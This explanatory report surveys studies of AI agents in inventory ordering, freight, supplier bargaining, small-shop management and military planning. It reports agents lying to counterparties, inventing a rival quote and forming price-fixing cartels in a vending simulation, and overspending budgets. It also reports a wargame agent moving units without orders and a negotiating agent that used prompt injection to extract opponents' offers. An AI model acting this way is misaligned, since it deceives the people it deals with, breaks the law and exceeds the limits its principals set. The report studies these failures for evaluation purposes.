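The simplest remedy was a budget cap, a hard limit that software enforces outside the model. When an agent that had run out of stock tried to place a huge order, the cap reduced it before it reached the supplier. In the 20-week game this lowered average cost by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4, but by only 3% for the small Qwen model, which rarely needed it. Over 25 weeks the cap helped Qwen-3 4B much more, cutting average cost by 22%, the cost of the worst run by 45%, and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%.

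The 25-week test capped each agent's spending at twice total customer demand. No company knows that figure in advance, so a firm would have to base its cap on a forecast. If demand then tripled, the cap would stop the agent from ordering enough to meet it, so somebody has to be able to raise the cap quickly.

Sharing a small amount of information helped. Long and colleagues added a coordinating agent that could see the whole chain and pass on selected data but made no decisions. When it told every firm what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 and 7% for the small Qwen model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini a lot, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Data on stock and deliveries in transit helped little and often made the swings larger.

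*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* found the opposite about stock data. When every agent could see every firm's stock and backlog, orders became steadier with all the models, and the average cost of a GPT-5 team fell from 567 to 412. Differences in demand patterns and models may account for some of the disagreement. The improvement in this study may also come partly from asking the agents to think about the whole chain, because agents with shared data were told to use it for "globally optimal decisions", while the others were told to rely only on their local information.

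The wording of an agent's instructions can have a large effect on its costs. When Long and colleagues changed the stated goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. They describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible, but in their own results the change raised GPT-5 mini's costs by 22% and the small Qwen model's by 70%. A company that rewords an ordering agent's instructions should test the agent again, even if the new wording seems to mean the same thing.

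Majority voting did not help. Long and colleagues had the model answer each ordering question 10 times, and then 100 times, and used the most common answer, but runs still differed widely and extreme orders remained. They blame systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog, which taking more samples does not remove. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an error that was the same every time would produce identical runs. Their mathematical model suggests that voting reduces the random differences between decisions without removing them, and that the supply chain amplifies those that remain.

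Training brought the largest improvement. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games and adjusted it to favour decisions that led to lower costs. They tried scoring decisions by the whole chain's costs and by the costs of the firm that made them. In the best version, they scored each order by the firm's own costs from that week to the end of the game. They trained one model on all four firms' experience, and each firm ran its own copy. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 13%. The training games used random demand, so the model had not simply memorised the jump from 4 cases to 8 used in the test.

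They also trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs and experience. Orders varied slightly less, but the extreme ones remained, and average cost was higher than with no training. The successful version also scored each firm on its own costs, so its advantage probably came from learning across all four positions. Four independent companies could copy this only by giving someone access to all their cost records.

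Improving one firm's agent can raise costs for the rest of the chain. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, replacing the wholesaler's, distributor's or factory's agent with a stronger one lowered that firm's costs but raised the chain's total when firms could not see each other's stock. The stronger agent responded more skilfully to misleading orders, which made its own orders more misleading for the next firm. A manufacturer whose costs fell after it upgraded its purchasing agent would have no reason to suspect that its suppliers' costs had risen as a result.

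### Agents against ordinary ordering software

Most companies that consider an ordering agent already have software that calculates orders, so they need to know whether the agent does better. Long and colleagues did not test a standard inventory algorithm. In their earlier article, they observed that the newer models often used the order-up-to rule without being told to. Ordinary software can apply that rule at almost no cost and give the same answer every time.

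*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* included a simple rule that adjusts its target to recent average demand. Every model in the study produced a statistically significant bullwhip effect, but the rule did not. This counted against the rule in the study, which aimed to find software that behaves like people. For a company, it would be an advantage, although the study gives no costs for the rule.

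*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. It tests a standard algorithm, an agent, and two combinations of them on 1,320 single-product ordering problems, 600 of them built from real H&M sales. The algorithm orders enough to bring stock up to a target level, with a cap on each order. Scores are profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Flash.

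| Who decides | All problems | Steady demand | Rising demand | Some orders never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.626 | 0.154 |
| Agent alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.353 |
| Agent forecasts, algorithm sets the order | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.218 |
| Algorithm suggests, agent sets the order | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.385 |

With steady demand, the agent mistook random noise for trends, and the algorithm won easily. The agent did better when demand was rising because it detected the change sooner. Its overall lead depends on the problems in which a quarter of all orders vanished. The algorithm cannot detect a lost order, so it keeps counting the goods as about to arrive. Without those problems, the algorithm alone averages about 0.59 and the agent alone about 0.57. Few companies lose a quarter of their orders, and a programmer could make the algorithm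 write off any delivery that is long overdue.

The agent also responded little to the relative costs of running out and overstocking. When the two were equally expensive, the algorithm had leftover stock in 47% of periods and the agent in 74%. When running out was 19 times as expensive as overstocking, the algorithm's figure rose to 60% and the agent's to 76%.

Running a whole shop is harder than ordering one product. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put agents built on seven recent models in charge of a simulated supermarket for 180 days. The agents had to reorder stock, set prices, choose suppliers, and deal with ageing stock and limited cash. Only a few of the models kept the shop going for the full period, and even the best fell far short of a reference policy. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because the policy had information the agents lacked. But the agents also failed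 to look up relevant facts and did not stick to a consistent plan, faults that a test of single orders would not reveal.

The Beer Game studies used small or older models, and newer models have improved quickly at a related task. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) asked models to write an ordering rule as a program instead of choosing each order. On six problems small enough for a computer to find the best possible policy, the rule from GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, cost between 30% and 79% more than the optimum. The rule from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, cost at most 0.14% more. On all 20 harder problems, the newer model's rules beat the best standard policy, even though Baek had tuned the standard policies separately for each problem.

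Baek also tested a larger network, in which one warehouse supplied ten stores. There the model's program cost 11% less on average than a tuned order-up-to rule. This result covers only two problems, and when Baek repeated the request, the quality of the programs varied by up to 6.8 percentage points. A company could request several programs, test them on past sales and keep the best.

Having the model write the rule avoids much of the agent bullwhip. Once the company has chosen a program, the same stock figures always produce the same order, so the model's randomness no longer enters the chain every week. People can also read the program before they use it. GPT-5.6 Sol's main inventory program was a variation on a published rule. It estimates how much stock will be left when the next delivery arrives and orders a little extra when that estimate is uncertain. The program can still produce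 an ordinary bullwhip effect if its forecasts overreact. Baek also gave the model exact costs, delivery times and demand patterns, which a real company would have to work out for itself.

A company that uses such a program still needs somebody to notice when the program's assumptions stop being true. If deliveries are reliable but demand is shifting, the results from Baek and colleagues support letting an agent update the forecast while the program calculates the order. If shipments are going missing, they support letting the agent change the order directly.

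People can also improve the results. Baek and colleagues had 69 participants play three of the problems in a classroom. Participants who chose the orders themselves after seeing suggestions from both the algorithm and the agent scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the same agent working alone. When the agent placed the orders and participants could only give it guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the agent alone. But these participants managed one product at a time. A buyer responsible for 10,000 products can give that much attention to only a few, such as those with overdue deliveries or a sudden jump in the suggested order.

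## Agents in freight, purchasing and supplier bargaining

Companies already use AI agents to agree terms with suppliers and get goods delivered once they know how much to order. In freight, the agents mostly do routine processing, where nobody is trying to mislead them, but in purchasing some of them bargain with suppliers, who gain from their mistakes.

### Freight

C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges transport for shippers, has published more about its agents than most companies. In 2025, it announced that it had more than 30 agents, which quoted prices, processed orders, classified freight, made appointments and tracked shipments, and that they had automated more than 3 million tasks. In March 2026, C.H. Robinson (2026) said it had hundreds of agents. These are the company's own figures, and it uses them to sell its services.

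Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle* describes an agent that picks the freight class, a standard category that American carriers use to price goods that share a truck. The agent searches a database of classes, as a clerk would, then checks its work and decides. The main gain is speed. Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* reports that an emailed order that once took four hours to process now takes 90 seconds. An agent that fast is unlikely to be waiting for a person to approve each step, so this looks like supervised or unsupervised action. That is reasonable for frequent decisions whose results show within days.

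C.H. Robinson measures its results mainly in volume and time saved. Its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, said in McKinsey's *The Exchange* that agents save 600 hours a day, roughly a day's work for 75 people, and that productivity has risen by more than 40% since the end of 2022. The productivity figure reflects everything the company changed in that period. The 3 million tasks are also a small part of its business, because it handles 37 million shipments a year and one shipment can involve several tasks. These figures don't include an error rate, which another company would need to decide whether to copy the arrangement.

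### Supplier contracts

Walmart, the shipping group Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use agents to bargain with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The agents are attractive because they handle more supplier deals than any human team could, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, which also reports that the terms are binding. Neither account gives the savings, the share of talks that failed, or a comparison with human buyers. The degree of delegation is also unclear, since a person may still sign a binding contract that an agent has negotiated.

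### How a bargaining agent works

Suppose a supermarket chain wants an agent to renew a contract for 100,000 cardboard boxes a year. The agent needs a walk-away limit, the price above which the chain would be better off with no deal. Another supplier has quoted $1.00 a box, and switching would cost $2,000, or 2 cents a box, so the limit is $1.02. The agent also needs a target, say $0.90, so that it doesn't accept the first price below the limit.

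The supplier also has a limit, which the agent does not know. If that limit is $0.88, any price between $0.88 and $1.02 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and they have $14,000 a year to divide. At $0.95, each side gains $7,000 a year.

Next come the issues the agent may trade. The supplier is short of cash, so being paid after 15 days instead of 60 is worth $3,000 a year to it and costs the chain only $1,000. The agent can compare offers that mix the two issues with a simple sum:

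Chain's gain = 100,000 × ($1.02 − price) − cost of paying early

At $0.93 with early payment, the chain and the supplier each gain $8,000, which is $1,000 more than each would gain at $0.95 with the old payment terms. Older models were poor at such calculations. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of bargaining tests built on business-school cases, GPT-4.1 calculated correctly 5.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so every time.

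The agent then makes a first offer below its target price, checks each reply for signs of what the supplier cares about, and makes small concessions, preferably in return for something. If the supplier will not go below $1.02, the agent should end the talks.

To close a deal, the agent records the agreed terms in a fixed format, and ordinary software checks them against the hard limits. This step can fail even after a good negotiation. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid record only 68% of the time. It often failed because it added an explanation to otherwise correct terms.

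The chain might give the agent a mandate to sign one-year renewals worth up to $100,000 on the standard contract, which would cover this deal, and have it send anything larger or longer to a buyer. A more cautious chain would have a buyer sign everything.

### Which styles win

The largest study of agents bargaining with each other is a competition led by researchers at MIT. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people from more than 40 countries write instructions for agents, which then carried out 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The researchers measured how much value each agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how satisfied the other agent was, and how many turns the talks took.

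Vaccaro and colleagues also had a model rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents claimed more value than cold ones, but only because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. For example, a warm agent that gains $10 per deal and closes 90% of its negotiations would average $9.00 per negotiation, while a cold one that gains $13 per deal and closes 60% would average $7.80.

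The agent Inject+Voss won the prize for the most value claimed. Its designer, Taivo Pungas, describes the agent in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'*. The Portuguese business school Católica-Lisbon reports that another agent, Therapist 2.0, came first for the other side's satisfaction.

| Agent | Its instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NegoMate | Work out priorities, price range and walk-away limit before the first offer, and keep them hidden | Best overall |
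| Inject+Voss | Trick the other agent into revealing its offers, then challenge weak ones | Most value claimed, but in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction |
| Therapist 2.0 | Build rapport, then use what it learns to get as much as possible | Best for the other side's satisfaction, and strong on value claimed |
| The Art of the Deal | Be ruthless and ignore fairness | Others often walked away, so it struggled to claim value |

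Inject+Voss used *prompt injection*, hiding an instruction in a message so that the agent reading it obeys. It sent what looked like a system instruction asking the other agent to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised the answers would stay private. When the other agent later offered less than it had listed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that. Pungas adds that agents often gave away their limits when somebody merely asked them to repeat their offers or gradually proposed worse terms. Pungas works for Pactum, which sells bargaining agents and so benefits if buyers distrust unprotected models, but the competition supports the warning. A company can reduce the risk by keeping its true limit in separate software and giving the agent only the offers it may make next.

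The results on warmth are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The agents also never met again after a deal, whereas a company may deal with the same supplier for ten years. Inject+Voss would probably do worse in repeated dealings, since suppliers remember being cheated.

### Agents against trained people

Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested GPT-5 against students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the available gains. It was always the buyer, which may explain part of its advantage. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with seven issues, the students, who had just been coached on that kind of problem, took 53.8%, a lead that could be due to chance. An agent that bargains as well as a trained student is good enough for many routine contracts, although the students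 were not professional buyers.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues measured how often models lied when bargaining with each other, and found rates from about 11% for Grok 4 to about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in talks over several issues to 50% in talks over price alone, perhaps because claims about costs and rival quotes are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share. A purchasing manager who chooses an agent by its savings alone may therefore choose one that lies to suppliers.

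The models kept to their walk-away limits in 95% to 100% of cases. But Zhu, Cui and colleagues had chosen these 13 models from 326, partly by using a test of walking away. A company that picks a model without such a test should not expect the same reliability.

### The $900 phone

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that had $500 to spend on an iPhone priced at about $1,000. It negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone. The agent should have walked away, because the seller was probably never going to accept $500. A later section covers the legal question of whether the user would have to pay.

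In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. Buyers' agents knew the list price and their own budget, while sellers' agents knew the list price and the estimated wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every model, with five budgets for each product. The largest budget was 20% above the list price. The smallest was 20% below the wholesale cost, so the only correct result was no deal.

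Buyers' agents went over budget in 0.4% of cases with GPT-4o mini, 2.7% with o3 and 11.8% with the small Qwen2.5-7B. No model overspent when the budget was at or above the list price, so these averages understate the risk to a buyer whose budget is below it. For a buyer with a $500 budget, a payment system that blocks larger payments would prevent these purchases with any model.

When budgets were large, some buyers' agents revealed how much they could spend, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary. The seller's agent then raised its price to match, and the buyer's agent paid more than the list price. Buyers' agents also won smaller discounts when they had larger budgets, probably in part because an agent with a small budget can only accept a low price. Still, a company should base its agent's target price on market prices rather than on the budget.

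Zhu, Sun and colleagues then matched strong agents with weak ones. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 6% off the list price. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, DeepSeek-R1 got 17% off. Buyers with weak agents paid 1% to 2% more than when the agents were evenly matched, while sellers with weak agents received 7% to 14% less.

Stanford HAI calls this last figure a profit loss of up to 14%, but the study calculates it from the average payment, before subtracting the seller's costs. The loss of profit would be much larger. For example, a supplier that sells for $100 and has costs of $80 makes $20. If its price falls by 14%, it makes $6, which is 70% less.

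GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and few companies would use it now. A later experiment found a gap in bargaining results between much newer models. For one week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal*. They closed these deals without human involvement, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, and people then exchanged the goods.

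Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which it randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45. The average sale in the real market was about $22, so each gap is more than a tenth of the typical price. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they had done worse. A small supplier with a weaker agent could lose money this way for years, because it sees only its own agent's deals.

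### Agents that run a small business

A purchasing agent also has to find suppliers, track deliveries and deal with people who want something from it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, tested these tasks together by having Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes below cost.

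Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent running the shop had newer models and better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the enforced procedures among the most useful changes. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the first agent, and Anthropic found it had many of the same blind spots.

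A person had to approve every purchase throughout, because the agent had no access to a payment system. But the agent still nearly made other costly commitments. It was ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. A spending cap would not have prevented either commitment, so a mandate also has to list the kinds of agreement an agent may make.

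The agent did worse when people tried to exploit it. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test the shop, and they found ways to get free goods. Futurism reports that the agent at the newspaper started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent faces dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and that its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. All three are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy would make.

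*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported a test in which three newer models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because rivals could take each other's customers.

The models also learned to email each other about prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a rival's quote to get a lower price from a supplier, and that in other simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Price fixing is illegal in most countries. Opus 4.8, an earlier model, had largely stopped using such tactics, so a company cannot assume that each new version will behave better than the last. The company needs to check a sample of the agent's messages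 after every upgrade, because the profit figure will not show whether the agent lied or fixed prices.

### Small suppliers and unequal agents

Stanford HAI warns that as the largest companies automate their bargaining, suppliers with fewer resources could lose millions. The study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues gives some support to this concern, because a weak agent cost sellers far more than buyers, and in purchasing the small firm is often the seller.

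The large company can also lose. PYMNTS recounts a hypothetical case from a World Economic Forum article in which an agent, following its instructions exactly, renegotiates supplier contracts for small gains until a critical supplier collapses. As in the sole-supplier problem, the savings appear immediately and the damage comes later.

The main reply is that cheap bargaining lets companies make deals nobody had time to negotiate. Suppose improving a small contract is worth $1,000 a year to a company, but negotiating it would cost $3,000 in staff time. The company will offer its standard terms. If an agent can do the job for $20, the company has reason to ask whether the supplier would prefer faster payment or a longer contract.

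Negotiating with an agent benefits the supplier only if the agent looks for trades that help both sides. If it bargains over price alone, the supplier loses every dollar the company gains, and was better off when nobody at the company had time to negotiate. Capable agents can find trades that help both sides. In a job negotiation with several issues, pairs of GPT-5 agents scored 0.96 on the *PieArena* measure of joint gains, compared with 0.87 for pairs of students. Whether agents can make these trades depends on what the company allows them to offer.

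Small suppliers can use agents too, and they may not need the most expensive model. Everyone in the MIT competition had to rely on written instructions, and the winner succeeded largely through careful preparation. Zhu, Cui and colleagues gave models a planning aid that tracked both sides' interests. The aid raised Claude Opus 4.5's joint gains from 0.80 to 0.90 but barely changed GPT-5's. It also narrowed the gaps between models when they competed.

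However, better preparation does not give a supplier another customer. Early payment is worth 3 cents a box to the box maker, so the chain's offer of $0.93 with early payment is worth $0.96. If the box maker could sell its boxes elsewhere for $0.98, it would have no reason to accept, however good the chain's agent was. But if the chain buys 80% of its output, the box maker may have to accept almost anything. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will stay at the table even if treated badly. The need to avoid a breakdown, which held back ruthless agents in the competition, would then do little to protect the supplier.

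The chain can use the agent's mandate to protect suppliers it depends on, for instance by requiring a buyer's approval before the agent asks one of them for a second price cut within a year. It should track late deliveries and supplier failures alongside savings. Otherwise, a price that is driving the box maker out of business will appear in its reports as a success.

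## Using agents to draft military plans

Military planners spend most of their time collecting facts and preparing options before anyone commits to one. The US Army divides the work into seven steps. A staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, wargames them and compares them. The commander then chooses one, and the staff writes the order. Agents can help with all seven steps, but officers and researchers have tested them on only a few, mostly in exercises.

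Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, about 4,000 soldiers, to capture a river bridge by dawn on Thursday so the rest of the division can cross.

### Receiving and analysing the mission

When a brigade receives an order, its staff alerts the units, collects maps and reports, and divides up the time available. An agent can find the documents and draft a timetable within minutes, but it needs access to classified networks and up-to-date figures. If the files list 60 working trucks but 20 have since broken down, the staff will start planning with a wrong timetable.

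The staff then works out what the order requires. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a proposed design for planning software, describes mission analysis as identifying the higher commander's intent and the stated tasks, then inferring the tasks that the order leaves out. The brigade's order mentions the bridge but not clearing mines from the approach road or keeping that road open for fuel trucks, though the crossing depends on both. An agent can compare the order with doctrine and with reports on the terrain and the enemy, then list the tasks, shortages and assumptions. If it misses a task, every course of action will probably omit that task.

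The US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, tried using agents for mission analysis. According to Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), 14 students analysed a mission largely by hand while two others built agents to do it. One agent extracted tasks, constraints and risks from the order. A second described the terrain and the enemy, using only the intelligence documents, the basic order and the relevant doctrine. A third combined their outputs into a mission statement and suggested criteria for judging courses of action, and a fourth turned the results into slides. The agents ran on equivalents of GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

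The 14 students took about five hours. The pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents, so the work took about 4 person-hours instead of 70. The article rates the agents' briefing as 60% equivalent to the students', or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The agents wrote clearer mission statements than the students did but left out the risk assessment. The article attributes this to gaps in the agents' instructions, and a commander could easily miss such an omission in a polished briefing. An instructor and a student at the college wrote the article, which describes a single trial and does not name the graders or explain the scoring.

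Person-hours also don't measure what a staff gains by doing the work itself. The article acknowledges that an agent's tidy output can hide trade-offs that people would have brought up by arguing. Officers who have argued about the bridge for five hours will also know the plan well enough to change it when something goes wrong. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study funded by the Pentagon's AI office, Jensen favours smaller staffs supported by agents but wants officers who can take over if the networks fail. A brigade that had cut its planners from 14 to two would struggle to take over the planning.

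### The 36% claim

The most heavily advertised claim about using agents to draft military plans is that they make mission analysis 36% faster. Its promoters link the figure to Thunderforge, a programme run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Thunderforge would automate staff work, help draft plans and run wargames. Scale AI, the American company leading the work, said the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would be the first users.

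Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook, gives the fullest version of the 36% claim. It credits "a leading defense research organization" with finding that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good. Scale AI's sales page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, repeats the number without citing a study. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the company's advertisement for the eBook, applies it to "strategic and operational planning time" as a whole. That is a much larger claim, because if mission analysis takes a third of the planning time, cutting it by 36% shortens the whole process by only 12%.

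None of these accounts names the research organisation, gives the number of teams, or makes clear whether they used Thunderforge. Until somebody publishes the test, a buyer should treat the figure as a vendor's description of it. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026), written to persuade NATO governments to adopt agents, still left operational evidence to later papers. Tadross and Jonker (2026), who work for Scale AI, are more cautious than the company's advertising. They write in *Agentic Warfare* that AI is unreliable without humans and that the Pentagon still has to find out which parts of planning AI improves.

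### Developing courses of action

A brigade might drive up a road at night, cross a river by boat upstream of its target and attack from the far bank, or land troops by helicopter. A full course of action sets out which units move, when, by what route and with what support. An agent can quickly produce many combinations and check each for fuel, range and timing. It needs accurate data on units and weapons, and a clear standard for a valid option.

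The US Air Force has tested this step in its DASH experiments. In DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, software had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three options in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the tools' options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud. Someone skimming the list might miss the weather problem if the aircraft was suitable and within range.

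The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, although its developers had only two weeks to build it. The two accounts may both be right, since people also make many mistakes. It adds that changing one algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30% of 6,000 solutions were invalid, staff would have to find 1,800 bad ones, so extra options help only to the extent that somebody can check them.

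In DASH 3, held that autumn, 97% of the best tool's options were valid, compared with 48% of people's. The Air Force says the tools were up to 90% faster, which would mean about two minutes instead of 19, but it also reports that they took less than one minute.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave most of the caveats himself in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and gave them an hour under pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants usually work with classified performance data, but were given unclassified approximations and about 20 pages of new material,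 much of which they forgot or misremembered.

The tools received the same material, but the company behind the best one had already reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could read them. The comparison of 19 minutes with one minute excludes that preparation, which somebody would have to repeat in a real crisis as new reports came in. The 97% is also just one tool's score, and the Air Force's account omits the scores of the weaker ones. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

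DASH 3 is hard to compare with DASH 2 because of how it handled weather. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% figure may therefore be weak evidence that the tools had stopped making mistakes such as choosing an infrared weapon in cloudy conditions.

In the Air Force's model of battle management, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If software did every step, got each one right 97% of the time, and made independent errors that nobody corrected, about 67% of plans would be free of errors. People would catch some of the errors, but a high score on one step is weak evidence that a whole plan is right.

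In May 2026, the Air Force began testing planning steps together in an experiment that linked AI tools from different companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. One tool identified possible targets and other objects of interest, the next matched forces to them, and the third generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said a team that had needed up to an hour for one task could now do five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data and gave no error rate. Future experiments will be harder to score. Ohlund says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the programme is moving to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

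The Army has its own tool, COA-GPT, described in Goecks (2024). It gives a language model excerpts from doctrine along with text and images about the mission. The model drafts courses of action within seconds and revises them when the commander comments. Goecks tested it in a military version of the computer game *StarCraft II*, against an expert human and against software that had learned by trial and error. Playing out a plan reveals weaknesses that officers might miss on paper, though a game leaves out most of what goes wrong in a battle.

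COA-GPT was still experimental in July 2026, when the Army took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that officers can now sketch on a shared map to show the agents what they want, because putting a commander's intent into words for a machine had proved difficult. The Army says the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it gives no measurements from the exercise.

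The DASH results support using agents for first drafts, especially when a staff faces an unfamiliar problem and has little time. But such a staff is less likely to spot a subtle error. A brigade without a helicopter specialist might use an agent to produce a landing plan that nobody on its staff could write or check. It should send the plan to someone at division who is qualified to check it.

### Wargaming and comparing

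In a wargame, the staff plays out each course of action in turns, with one side moving, the other reacting, and the first responding. If a brigade drives up a road at night, for example, the enemy might shell the road or blow up a bridge. An agent can play the enemy, estimate losses, and track fuel and ammunition. It needs location data it can read, tables of how likely each weapon is to hit, and officers who will correct it when it makes the enemy act too conveniently for the plan.

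*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal, describes a November 2025 exercise in which thirty-two officers, in two groups, planned a campaign in the Indo-Pacific against a strong opponent. They entered each unit's task, purpose and position in a spreadsheet, using a numbered grid because language models reason poorly about maps. An AI agent returned an account of the fighting, with losses, new positions and fuel stocks. The officers finished nine turns in less than three hours, while teams working by hand finished one or two. The nine turns appear to be the total for both groups, so the fair comparison may be four or five turns per group with one or two.

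In the sixth turn, the agent identified a fuel shortage at a base before the officers responsible for supplies did. But the officers had to correct the agent repeatedly. They raised the lethality of enemy missiles when the agent set it too low, and they stopped it from moving supply units without orders. Earlier versions, without the tables and fixed formats, had favoured the American side. The authors, who include instructors and students at the college, recommend AI wargaming for every planning exercise there.

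They also suggest that the nine turns were equivalent to 900, because the agent simulated chance events hundreds of times within each turn. Repeated simulation estimates the odds more accurately for the moves the players chose, but it doesn't explore moves that nobody made. For example, simulating a night attack on a defended bridge a hundred times won't show what the brigade should do if the bridge is gone.

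The choice of enemy moves matters more. An agent that drafted the plan may play the enemy poorly, because it may overlook the same weakness twice. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* proposes training wargame models on doctrine, past battles and courses of action that experts selected as best. Such a model would probably learn the experts' blind spots as well. At least one officer should therefore play the enemy without seeing the agent's suggestions.

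Even so, agents may help most with wargaming. *The Agentic Coalition* points out that staffs often drop it first in a crisis because it takes too long, and a rough wargame that an agent finishes in an hour is better than none.

The staff then compares the courses of action, usually by scoring them against weighted criteria. For example, the staff might give the road attack 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for safety, and the boats 5 and 8. If speed counts for 60%, the road wins by 7.0 to 6.2. If safety counts for 60%, the boats win by 6.8 to 6.0. An agent can do the scoring and show how the ranking changes with the weights, but the weights depend on how many soldiers the commander will risk to save a few hours. In the mission analysis experiment, an agent proposed the criteria. A commander should approve both the criteria and the weights before seeing any scores, because otherwise the agent may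 already have settled the choice.

### The commander's choice and the order

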